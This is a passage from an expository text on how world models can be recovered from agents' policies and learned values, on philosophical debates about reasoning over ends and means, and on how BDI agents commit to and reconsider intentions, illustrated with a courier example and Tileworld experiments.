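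Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes the version in which a failed crossing loses the parcel for good. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomise. If its failure rate is δ for all goals up to depth d, where d counts the subgoals in a sequence, then

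|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A test with n attempts has depth 2n + 1, because the first move is one subgoal and each attempt adds two more: making the attempt and getting the right result. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth increases. An agent that is even moderately reliable at very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model in its policy.

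Rare events are an exception. With 50 attempts, a perfect courier treats any event with a probability below about 1.4% as if it never happens, because "no successes" is then the more likely option. An error of 0.01 in the probability matters little for a crossing that usually succeeds, but it matters a lot for a one-in-a-thousand accident.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error was still only 0.034 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience and goals of depth 50. For agents with 500 steps of experience, it stayed at about 0.155 regardless of goal depth. These agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model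 that is known to exist, but doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model have an implicit one.

### What simpler goals reveal

The result changes if every request concerns only the next state, such as "be at the clinic after one move". The agent's choice then shows which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability. They consider a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices fit any value between 0 and 1.

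Such choices can still carry information about how actions compare. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for just one reward function. The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities. With n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy provides exactly

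n log₂ m bits

This holds if the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state, and if the policy is deterministic and uses only the current state. It even holds for an agent that maximises its reward over a single step, provided it could start in any state.

There are mⁿ such policies, and in almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal. We can turn any environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is optimal by relabelling the actions in each state. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is optimal rules out all but 1/mⁿ of those environments.

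With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy reveals roughly 46 bits of information about the environment, while a complete model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent with one goal can therefore act optimally while knowing very little about its environment. The amount revealed also depends on the kind of reward. If the reward is 0 for certain actions and −1 for all others, the same policy is optimal in every environment, so it reveals nothing.

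Multi-step goals can be simpler than the ones in the first test, where the condition "exactly 25 of 50 attempts succeed" covers about 126 trillion different sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that an observer can ask the agent to choose between just two sequences, such as ten successes in a row and a few failures in a row. At P = 0.7, ten successes have a probability of 0.028, so the courier would rather aim for two failures (0.09) than ten successes, but would rather aim for ten successes than three failures (0.027). From these two choices, the observer can infer that P is between 0.698 and 0.755.

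For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the general rate of 1/√n in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The number of requests per transition grows only in proportion to n.

### Agents that randomise

Cifuentes proves that an agent can do only so well by choosing at random instead of learning about the world. If the courier tosses a coin to decide between "at most k" and "more than k", it picks the better option half the time and so has at least half the best possible chance of success. It can therefore achieve a failure rate of one half without knowing anything about P. To achieve a lower failure rate, the agent has to favour the better option whenever the two probabilities are far enough apart.

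The observer now looks for the k at which the agent's more frequent choice changes. With n attempts, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L/n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, which allows 50 attempts, this limit is about 0.121. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the limit is about 0.075.

Both limits are loose. With these numbers, either kind of agent must switch its preference as k goes from 24 to 25, which puts the estimate within 0.02 of the truth. But the randomising agent may choose the better option only 50.5% of the time. An observer who can't read the agent's probabilities might have to repeat the request tens of thousands of times to detect that preference.

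### Knowing a world without seeing it

Cifuentes proves that the same limit holds when the agent sees only part of its situation, and even when it sees nothing. This seems absurd at first, because it is hard to see how the courier's behaviour could reveal the chance of a successful crossing if fog makes every place look the same and the courier never finds out whether a crossing has succeeded.

After its first move, this courier can move at random. It will eventually reach the bridge and attempt a crossing, and it will keep returning until it has made all n attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, just as it would for a courier that could see, so with no time limit, wandering works as well as any other way of getting to the bridge. The courier only has to think about its first move, when it must judge whether more than k successes are likely. If it judges well for every k, we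 can infer the 0.7 from its choices.

The courier's "knowledge" of the world therefore doesn't include its own location. That knowledge also can't have come from the courier's observations, since they are all identical. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent and leaves open how it became so. Someone who could see the results may have trained it.

The case depends on the goals referring to the real states, which the courier can't see, and setting no time limit. If the goals referred only to the courier's observations, a courier whose observations never change could do perfectly well without knowing anything about the bridge. If late success counted for less, wandering would no longer be the best strategy, and the chance of success would depend on more than the odds of a crossing. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false. This is a serious restriction, because many practical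 tasks have deadlines.

### Recovering the model from learned values

Many agents learn a value for every action, and those numbers reveal more than the action the agent finally picks. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover a world model from an agent's learned action values, its policies and the rewards for its goals. They write the Bellman equation for each goal g as

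Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) M(s′,g), where M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

Here M(s′,g) is the reward for entering s′ plus the discounted value of being there. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts Q to fit the world. P-learning, Letcher and colleagues' method, keeps Q fixed and adjusts a candidate model P until the two sides of the equation agree.

If every action has one certain result, the observer only has to find the state whose M matches the action's value. Suppose the observer knows the action values of a courier with the usual reward, but not its map. "Take the bridge" has a value of 0.9 at the depot, so it must lead to a state with M = 0.9. The bridge fits, but so does the third road stop, because both are one move from the clinic. The depot and the second road stop also have the same M as each other.

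A small change in the rewards can break these ties. If entering the bridge earns an extra 0.01, the six values of M are all different:

| State | M with the usual reward | M with 0.01 for entering the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Third road stop | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Depot | 0.81 | 0.819 |
| Second road stop | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| First road stop | 0.729 | 0.729 |

Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world of this kind, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. If the rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of a tie is zero. But the learned values must be accurate enough to tell the states apart. In the example, the smallest gap is 0.009, so no method can guarantee the right answer once the learned values can be wrong by half of that.

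When actions have uncertain results, Q gives only an average of M over the possible next states, and many probability distributions can share the same average. To determine P in general, the goals' rewards must provide as many independent equations as there are states. One goal for each state, with a reward for being there, meets this condition. The equations then have a single solution except at certain discount factors.

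Fewer goals are enough if the observer knows that each action has only a few possible results. For example, a crossing attempt leads to either the clinic or the bridge. If the usual courier's value for an attempt is 0.959, the observer can solve P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0.863 = 0.959 to get P = 0.7. But in general, values for many policies and discount factors can't make up for having only one reward function.

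Letcher and colleagues tested this in FourRooms, a grid world of four connected rooms. One goal was enough to recover the world model almost perfectly when each move always had the same result. They used 4 goals when wind could blow the agent off course and 20 when it could be teleported.

They also trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents learned only four goals, each a target position for the fingertip, which is far fewer than the theory requires for a continuous world. The learned values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012, possibly because learning made the values of neighbouring states consistent with each other before it made them accurate.

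The researchers then used the recovered model to plan for goals the agents had never trained on, including a target joint speed. The resulting policies were nearly optimal. Across 42 network sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method, which uses a neural network that predicts how much the current state will change. That is a helpful starting point for a physical system. In another test, with a simulated car on a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained on positions with one trained on speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The agents may have learned the same slightly wrong model, or the method may have introduced the same errors into both recovered models.

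### Why guarantees have to be local

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents with a single failure rate for all goals up to some depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that if an agent is imperfect, doesn't randomise and looks only at the current state, no failure rate below 1 covers its goals at every depth.

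The proof takes a goal that the agent handles imperfectly and requires the agent to achieve it repeatedly. If the agent's chance of success each time is 90% of the best possible, its chance of seven successes in a row is less than half of the best possible, and its chance of 22 in a row is less than a tenth of the best possible. This assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would handle the goal alone.

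Such an agent also fails at much simpler tasks that need memory, such as leaving the depot once by the bridge and later by the road. The repetition argument is more interesting because it may also apply to agents with memory, if practice doesn't improve their chances.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum depth. Their proof also uses only a small set of goals for each transition, so an agent can fail badly at other goals and still reveal that transition's probability. But an observer of an agent that is unreliable overall needs some way to tell which answers to trust.

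Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately. The agent chooses between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts, for each r from 0 to n − 1. If its choices are consistent with the true probability and a failure rate of δ, which must be below one half, they certify the transition. The error for a certified transition is then at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

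With 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.044, compared with 0.075 for the earlier limit from Richens and colleagues. But the second term doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows, so the earlier limit is lower with more than about 250 attempts.

To certify a transition, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. The method can therefore check what the agent knows, but it can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar world works. Some of the accuracy is also unsurprising, because the tester discards answers that don't fit the known probability.

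The audit can still help decide what to trust an agent with. Lu and colleagues tested an agent in a 625-cell maze. It consistently found nearly optimal routes between a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the task involved a pen and paper placed at transitions that had failed certification.

Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be good enough. Without outside checks, an observer who assumes that the agent is competent may mistake this false model for the true one. Even an observer who knows that the agent is doing badly can't tell from its behaviour alone whether its model is wrong or it is planning badly with a correct one.

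### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't become competent at a wide range of multi-step goals without learning as much about the world as a model contains. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal models, because "the world is its own best model". A robot can find its way by looking as it goes, but looking doesn't help the courier with its first move, which it has to make before it first tries to cross.

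An agent "contains" a world model, in the sense used here, if some procedure can calculate the model from the agent's policy. The agent need not use the model to plan, or know what is in it in any deeper sense. Suppose a table lists the right first move for each test request, which would take about 100,000 entries for 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per test. Nothing in the table predicts what happens next, and it would be useless for any goal not listed, but it would pass every test and an observer could calculate all the transition probabilities from it.

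This sense of "contains" is weak, but it is stronger than some earlier ones. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) states that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that certain controllers don't randomise, and a controller that does the same thing in every state would count as a model under it. Other theorems describe an agent as if it had beliefs and a utility function, but such a description may fit an agent that acts completely at random. The first-move test is more demanding because the recovered probabilities have to match the real ones.

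That match depends on the agent being competent in the real world. If an agent performs well only by the standards of its own mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that model. A courier that wrongly believes crossings succeed half the time would switch at k = 25 instead of 35, so the observer would learn what the courier believes about the bridge but not how reliable the bridge is.

The Reacher agents show that a model of the world can be recovered from an agent that doesn't use it. They chose whichever action had the highest learned value and never predicted the next state. They had learned values only for positions, so they could not pursue a target speed themselves, but a separate planner could do so using the model recovered from those values.

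An auditor who wants to know what a plan would lead to can use an accurate model recovered from the agent's goals and policy, even if the agent doesn't use that model itself. But to predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, the auditor needs to know how it makes decisions.

Finding that out usually requires looking inside the agent. Researchers can change its internal representation of the world and see whether it acts as if the world had changed, as Arghal and colleagues did with a language model in a grid world. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts correctly to every such change must already have a causal model of the world.

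Probing an agent's internal activity can also reveal knowledge that its choices don't show. An agent with an accurate model may still choose badly because it makes planning mistakes. The first-move test could then give the wrong probabilities, while a probe might find the right ones.

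## Can a plan give an agent reason to keep or change its goals?

Every model so far has taken the agent's goal as given. The courier can discover that its map is wrong, but no calculation in an MDP could show that a delivery isn't worth 1. People often seem to revise their goals while they plan. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Henry Richardson's book of the same name, Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor, looks into the training and the work, and comes to prefer law school. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has reasoned about the goal itself or has only found a better way to get something they already wanted, such as an interesting career.

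### Reason as the servant of given ends

People usually trace the view that reason only serves goals an agent already has to the philosopher David Hume. In his *Treatise* of 1739–40, Hume argued that a desire is never contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. On this view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

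According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), many philosophers think Hume went further and held that not even a bad choice of means is unreasonable. For him, reason discovers truth and falsehood, and an intention is neither true nor false. If someone heads north on Interstate 95 to get to Memphis, their only mistake is the false belief that Memphis is on that road.

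The philosopher John Broome imagines someone in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the only escape is through an open window, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. This person has no false beliefs but is clearly irrational. The fault is in how the goal, the belief and the choice fit together, which can't be explained by a theory on which we can criticise people only for false beliefs.

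### Changing the end by working out the means

The American philosopher John Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before looking into what it will take to reach it and what will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates his view with someone walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, and the walker has poor balance. After thinking about the danger of falling, the walker decides that the lake isn't so attractive after all.

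Dewey, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), added that a wish isn't yet an aim. Many people must have dreamed of light without oil or matches, but this remained a dream until Edison studied how electric light occurs and gathered the means to produce it. Dewey also rejected the maxim that the end justifies the means, because every act has many consequences and nobody is entitled to count only the one they like.

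A Humean can accept most of this. Suppose the walker values the lake at 1 and an injury at −20, and has a one-in-ten chance of falling. Crossing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and staying is worth 0. The walker therefore drops the goal "get to the lake", but the reward function behind it hasn't changed. Dewey himself conceded that deliberation has to stop at things a person simply holds dear, although the person may question them on another occasion.

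Dewey's example of a man buying a suit is harder to fit into an MDP. The man usually cares more about price and durability than style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. Style may help him get the job, which is an ordinary instrumental reason to value it. He also expects to care more about style once he can afford it, so he has to decide how much weight to give to tastes he doesn't have yet. A fixed reward function would already specify that weight, but Dewey claims the man works it out while comparing actual suits.

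Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, describes specification, a kind of reasoning that replaces a vague end with a more definite one. It differs from both applying a rule and finding means. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, his dissertation, recommends the specification that fits best with all of the agent's other ends. The courier needed something like this once crossings became unreliable. "Reach the clinic" could then mean arriving reliably or arriving quickly, and the courier had no reason to choose between these until it looked at its routes.

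Richardson answers three objections to deliberating about ends:

- **Ends are what we deliberate from, so we can't deliberate about them.** He replies that people start from ends they happen to have and revise them while deciding what to do, as the would-be doctor does.
- **Ends conflict and have no common measure, so any choice between them is arbitrary.** He replies that our firmest judgements are often about particular cases, and we can use them to correct general principles.
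- **Justification has to stop at some ultimate end.** He replies that it has to stop, but not always at the same place.

Garver finds these replies convincing but points out that people sometimes have practical reasons to keep an end out of the discussion. Someone who accepts an end because of an argument may give it up after hearing another one.

### The requirement to intend the means

The person on the windowsill breaks a requirement that most philosophers accept in some form. An agent is incoherent if it intends an end E, believes that it will achieve E only if it now intends the means M, and doesn't intend M.

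The belief has to be about intending M, because an agent may foresee something without intending it. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth has to intend to use the instruments, but doesn't have to intend the pain they expect to cause. The word "now" also matters, because a new student who intends to earn a doctorate needn't yet intend to hand in the final paperwork. The philosopher Joseph Raz noted that cases of true incoherence may therefore be very rare.

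The requirement has two possible forms, which differ in what it covers:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend E and believe that M is necessary, you are required to intend M.
- **Wide scope:** you are required to do one of three things: intend M, stop intending E, or stop believing that M is necessary.

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. If people ought to do what rationality requires, the narrow version implies that the ruler ought to intend the murder. The wide version doesn't, because the ruler can comply by dropping the intention to stay in power. Philosophers such as Broome and Way (*Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*) therefore prefer the wide version.

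Under the wide version, dropping the end satisfies the requirement just as well as intending the means. Critics say that the ways of complying aren't equally rational. For example, a courier that intends to cross a toll bridge but won't pay could become coherent by persuading itself that there is no toll. The usual reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, is that separate rules forbid basing some attitudes on others. On this view, the courier's new belief fits its intentions but breaks a rule against wishful thinking.

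The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* raises a different difficulty. If the ruler can give up neither the intention nor the belief, only one way of complying is left, so the ruler again seems required to commit the murder. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, replies that we have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing ourselves, and that this reason doesn't apply to attitudes we can't change. Like the ruler, an agent with a built-in reward function can never give up its ultimate goal, although it can give up subgoals.

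Even the wide version needs an explanation of why incoherence is bad. Way suggests that an agent that keeps an end without intending the means wastes effort, for example by monitoring progress that it will never make. Others try to reduce the fault to inconsistent beliefs by claiming that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. Bratman's counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that they tend to ride without thinking. The cyclist isn't sure they will stop, yet the requirement to intend the means still applies.

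### How reasons pass from ends to means

Coherence doesn't show whether the agent should pursue the end. If it should, the reasons for the end normally also support the means, but explaining exactly how is surprisingly hard.

If you ought to achieve E, it doesn't follow that you ought to take every means sufficient for E. Some sufficient means cost too much. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying there would be sufficient, but it isn't sensible if the flight costs more than you will earn and a merchant ship will take you for free. Other sufficient means are pointless. Suppose a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that relieves pain, and a second drug would cancel the first and then combine with it to relieve the pain after all. The doctor has no reason to give the second drug, however cheap it is.

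A necessary means can't be superfluous, but it can be useless if the agent won't take the other steps the end requires. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and he has to accept the invitation before he can write the review. If he accepts, he probably won't write it. Suppose his review would be worth 1, someone else's would be worth 0.5, and he has a one-in-ten chance of finishing if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.1, and declining has an expected value of 0.5.

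In MDP notation, Q*(accept), the value of accepting if Procrastinate acts optimally afterwards, is 1, while the value of accepting under his actual policy is 0.1. Which value he should use depends on whether he can control what he does later. Benjamin Kiesewetter objects to telling Procrastinate that he ought to write the review and also ought to decline the invitation, because he can't do both.

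### Plans as filters, and the bootstrapping objection

So far, intentions have only linked an end to its means. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) also treats them as parts of larger plans. People settle some questions in advance because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Their plans are usually partial, with details to fill in later.

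Suppose the courier decides in the morning to take the bridge in the afternoon. This intention has three effects:

- **It calls for further means.** The courier now has to work out where to get change for the toll.
- **It filters options.** If another customer offers the courier a job on the far side of town at the same time, the courier can turn it down without comparing the two jobs from scratch.
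- **It resists reconsideration.** The courier doesn't recalculate the value of the road every hour, although important news can still reopen the question.

Bratman and others saw a problem, known as bootstrapping, with the view that the intention gives the courier a reason to get the change. White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, imagines deciding, for no good reason, to turn all the square tiles in a bathroom by 90 degrees. If the decision gave him a reason to take the means, he would have reasons to tear up the tiles, rotate them and stick them down again. Those steps are the whole project, so his silly decision would have given him a reason to carry it out.

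White also argues more generally that an agent should decide on an end by weighing the reasons for and against it, including the drawbacks of the means. If intending the end added to those reasons, the result of the deliberation would count as evidence in its own favour.

White argues against the view that only the value of an end gives reasons for the means, whatever the agent intends. He thinks this view fails when an agent has two good options. In his example, the agent has time either to visit his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or to see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Visiting Gilly would be a good way to spend the afternoon, and it requires crossing the river. But if the agent intends to see the exhibition, crossing the river would be a waste of time.

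Niko Kolodny and John Brunero have proposed that intentions matter because they help predict what an agent will do. On Kolodny's account, the strength of a reason to take a means depends on the reason for the end and on how likely the means is to help achieve that end. Someone who intends to go to the exhibition is unlikely to visit Gilly after crossing the river, so visiting Gilly gives them only a weak reason to cross.

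White objects that this allows a milder form of bootstrapping. Suppose the courier has time for only one of two deliveries, worth 1 and 2, and each requires several steps. It has unwisely decided on the first. It has a 90% chance of completing that delivery if it takes the first step, but would have only a 10% chance of completing the other if it started that one instead. The first steps are then worth 0.9 and 0.2, so the bad decision seems to have justified itself.

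The calculation is the same as for Procrastinate, and it is correct if the courier can't change its later behaviour. If it can, it should compare the two whole plans, which are worth 1 and 2. While deciding whether to keep its present intention, the courier shouldn't count a prediction that rests only on that intention.

In his own solution, White argues that an instrumental reason supports taking a means for the sake of a particular end. There is a reason to cross the river in order to see Gilly, but no reason simply to cross it. That reason comes from the value of seeing Gilly, so deciding to do the tile project gives no support for doing it.

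A plan can also give an agent ordinary reasons by changing its situation. Suppose the result of every move is certain, and the courier takes the road by mistake but can turn back along it. At the first stop, carrying on is worth 0.81, and returning to the depot to take the bridge is worth the same (0.9 × 0.9). At the second stop, carrying on is worth 0.9 and turning back only 0.729, so the courier should keep to its plan even though choosing it was a mistake. A courier placed at the second stop without any plan would have the same reason to go on, so this is not bootstrapping.

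When two options tie, as they do at the first stop, some philosophers accept that an intention can give the agent a reason to choose one of them. Even if it doesn't, a habit of sticking to intentions is useful here, because a courier that tossed a new coin after every move might turn round several times before getting anywhere.

### Rules for dropping a goal

Computer scientists turned Bratman's ideas into formal models of agents, which need exact rules for when to give up. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque define a persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it wants p to become true, believes that p isn't true yet, and keeps the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p can never be true. With ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always", this is

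GOAL(◇p) and BEL(¬p), and the agent keeps GOAL(◇p) until BEL(p) or BEL(□¬p)

This commitment is so strong that a courier with such a goal would keep trying to deliver a parcel after the clinic had cancelled the order. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a persistent goal relative to a condition q. The agent may drop this kind of goal when it comes to believe q is false. The condition can be the agent's reason for having a subgoal. If the courier wants a key only because the bridge is the best route, it can stop pursuing the key when it learns that the bridge has closed.

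Their definition separates intentions from passing wishes, but it doesn't specify how much bad news should make an agent reconsider. A condition such as "nothing better is available" could in principle cover every good reason to drop an intention, but the agent would then have to keep looking for better options, which is the work that commitment was supposed to save.

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture implements such commitments in software. A BDI agent has beliefs about its situation, desires, which are possible goals, and intentions, which are goals it has committed to. It first deliberates about what to achieve, then uses means-end reasoning to decide how, often choosing a ready-made plan from a library. As it acts, it updates its beliefs and may reconsider its intentions.

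In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three commitment strategies for these agents:

- A **blindly committed** agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A **single-minded** agent also drops an intention that it believes has become impossible.
- An **open-minded** agent also drops an intention when it no longer has the goal behind it.

A blindly committed courier that intends to cross a bridge will keep trying even if the bridge has collapsed, while a single-minded one will stop. If the bridge is fine but the clinic no longer wants the parcel, only an open-minded courier will turn back.

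### From intentions to policies and back

An MDP agent's policy covers every state in advance, while a BDI agent makes a new plan when something goes wrong. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) shows how to translate between the two.

An agent can turn a policy into an intention and a plan by tracing the policy from the current state, assuming that every action has its most likely result, and stopping at a local maximum, where no further step would be an improvement. The state reached is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. In the version of the courier's problem where a crossing succeeds with probability 0.7 and the courier can retry, the optimal policy gives the intention "be at the clinic" and the plan ⟨take the bridge, go on⟩. The plan doesn't cover a failed crossing, but if the courier makes a new plan from the same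 policy after each failure, it gets ⟨go on⟩ and behaves exactly as the policy requires.

Simari and Parsons prove that a BDI agent's plans follow the optimal policy if it always picks the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility, and if ties are broken the same way in both models. The result also holds when the agent sees only part of its situation, as long as both models use belief states. But the first condition is hard to meet because a typical BDI agent chooses its intention before it plans, when it doesn't yet know how many resources each intention will take or how likely it is to succeed. Simari and Parsons say this is why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

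Their method turns a plan into a policy by giving rising values to the states along the plan, using these values as rewards, and computing the policy with an MDP algorithm. For the bridge plan, the depot gets 1, the bridge 2 and the clinic 3, and all other states start at 0. Suppose the courier earns these amounts for entering each state, the result of every move is certain, and γ is 0.9. At the depot, the bridge route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and the road is worth 0.729 × 3, or about 2.19, so the policy follows the plan. The policy also covers states that the plan leaves out, such as the second road stop, where going on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

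If the courier could turn back on the bridge, these rewards would make it go back and forth forever, as the 0.3 bonus for entering the bridge did. They also aren't evidence that the plan was good, since anyone could construct rewards for the road plan in the same way.

The translation is most useful when a problem is too large to solve exactly. Someone who knows the area can write a few sensible plans, and value iteration can gradually extend them to other states by repeatedly applying the Bellman optimality equation to all states. The agent can stop the calculation at any time and use its current policy. If it strays from a plan early on, it may take the shortest way back to the planned path even when a better route exists.

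A BDI agent also switches intentions, and a policy built from its current plans doesn't include those switches. Capturing all of its behaviour would require working out what the agent would intend in every state, which Simari and Parsons expect to take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

### How often to think again

Reconsidering an intention takes time, but failing to reconsider wastes effort on goals that are no longer worth pursuing. Researchers have studied this trade-off in Tileworld, where agents originally had to push tiles into holes and avoid obstacles. Most of these experiments use the simplified version described earlier, in which holes appear and disappear and an agent only has to reach one. The agent can move in eight directions on the grid and knows where all the holes are.

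In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents with different degrees of commitment in Tileworld, a simulation in which holes worth points appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious one reconsiders after every action. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured effectiveness as the share of available points each agent scored. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. Cautious agents did better in fast-changing worlds if planning took little time, because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

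A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the agent's next target is always four moves away, and each target has a fixed chance of vanishing in the time one move takes. A bold agent thinks once and makes all four moves. A cautious agent thinks before every move and switches to a new target if the old one has vanished. The table shows how many targets each agent reaches in the time it takes to make 100 moves.

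| Time to think | Chance of vanishing per move | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 moves | 1% | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| 0.1 moves | 30% | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 1 move | 1% | 19.0 | 11.9 |
| 1 move | 30% | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Cautious agents do best only when the world changes quickly and thinking takes little time. If thinking takes as long as moving, a cautious agent spends half its time thinking, and more targets vanish in the meantime.

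No fixed rate of reconsideration is best in every environment, so Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge let the agent decide as it runs whether another round of deliberation is worth the time it takes. In later work with Parsons, they modelled this decision as a Markov decision process (MDP).

These experiments compared BDI agents only with each other. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons asked how far such agents fall short of the best possible behaviour. They compared Schut's agent with MDP agents at different rates of change, with 20 runs for each rate. They could solve the MDP exactly only for grids of about 4 × 4, so they had to simplify it for larger grids.

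On a 7 × 7 grid, the full MDP has about 10¹⁶ states. One simplification limits the agent to considering the three nearest holes, which leaves fewer than a million states. Another joins the solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moves with the agent. The agent that considered three holes did best of the simplified MDP agents, and it reached a larger share of the holes than the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. One likely reason is that the BDI agent planned a route to only one hole at a time, while the MDP agent could also consider which holes it would be near afterwards.

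The result was reversed on a 20 × 20 grid, where the BDI agent did far better than two simplified MDP agents when the world changed slowly, and never did worse, even though it had to pause to plan. At the highest rates of change, all the agents did about equally badly because most holes vanished before the agents could reach them.

Simari and Parsons call their results preliminary and their simplifications crude. On the large grid, the agents also differed both in how they planned and in how much they could see. The BDI agent could see all 400 squares, while the MDP agent with the moving window could see only three squares in each direction, so a better approximation might have closed some of the gap. But the full MDP for that grid has about 10¹²³ states, so any agent that plans there has to leave almost all of them out of its calculations. By committing to one hole at a time, the BDI agent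 could ignore most possible futures and still head for a hole on the far side of the grid.
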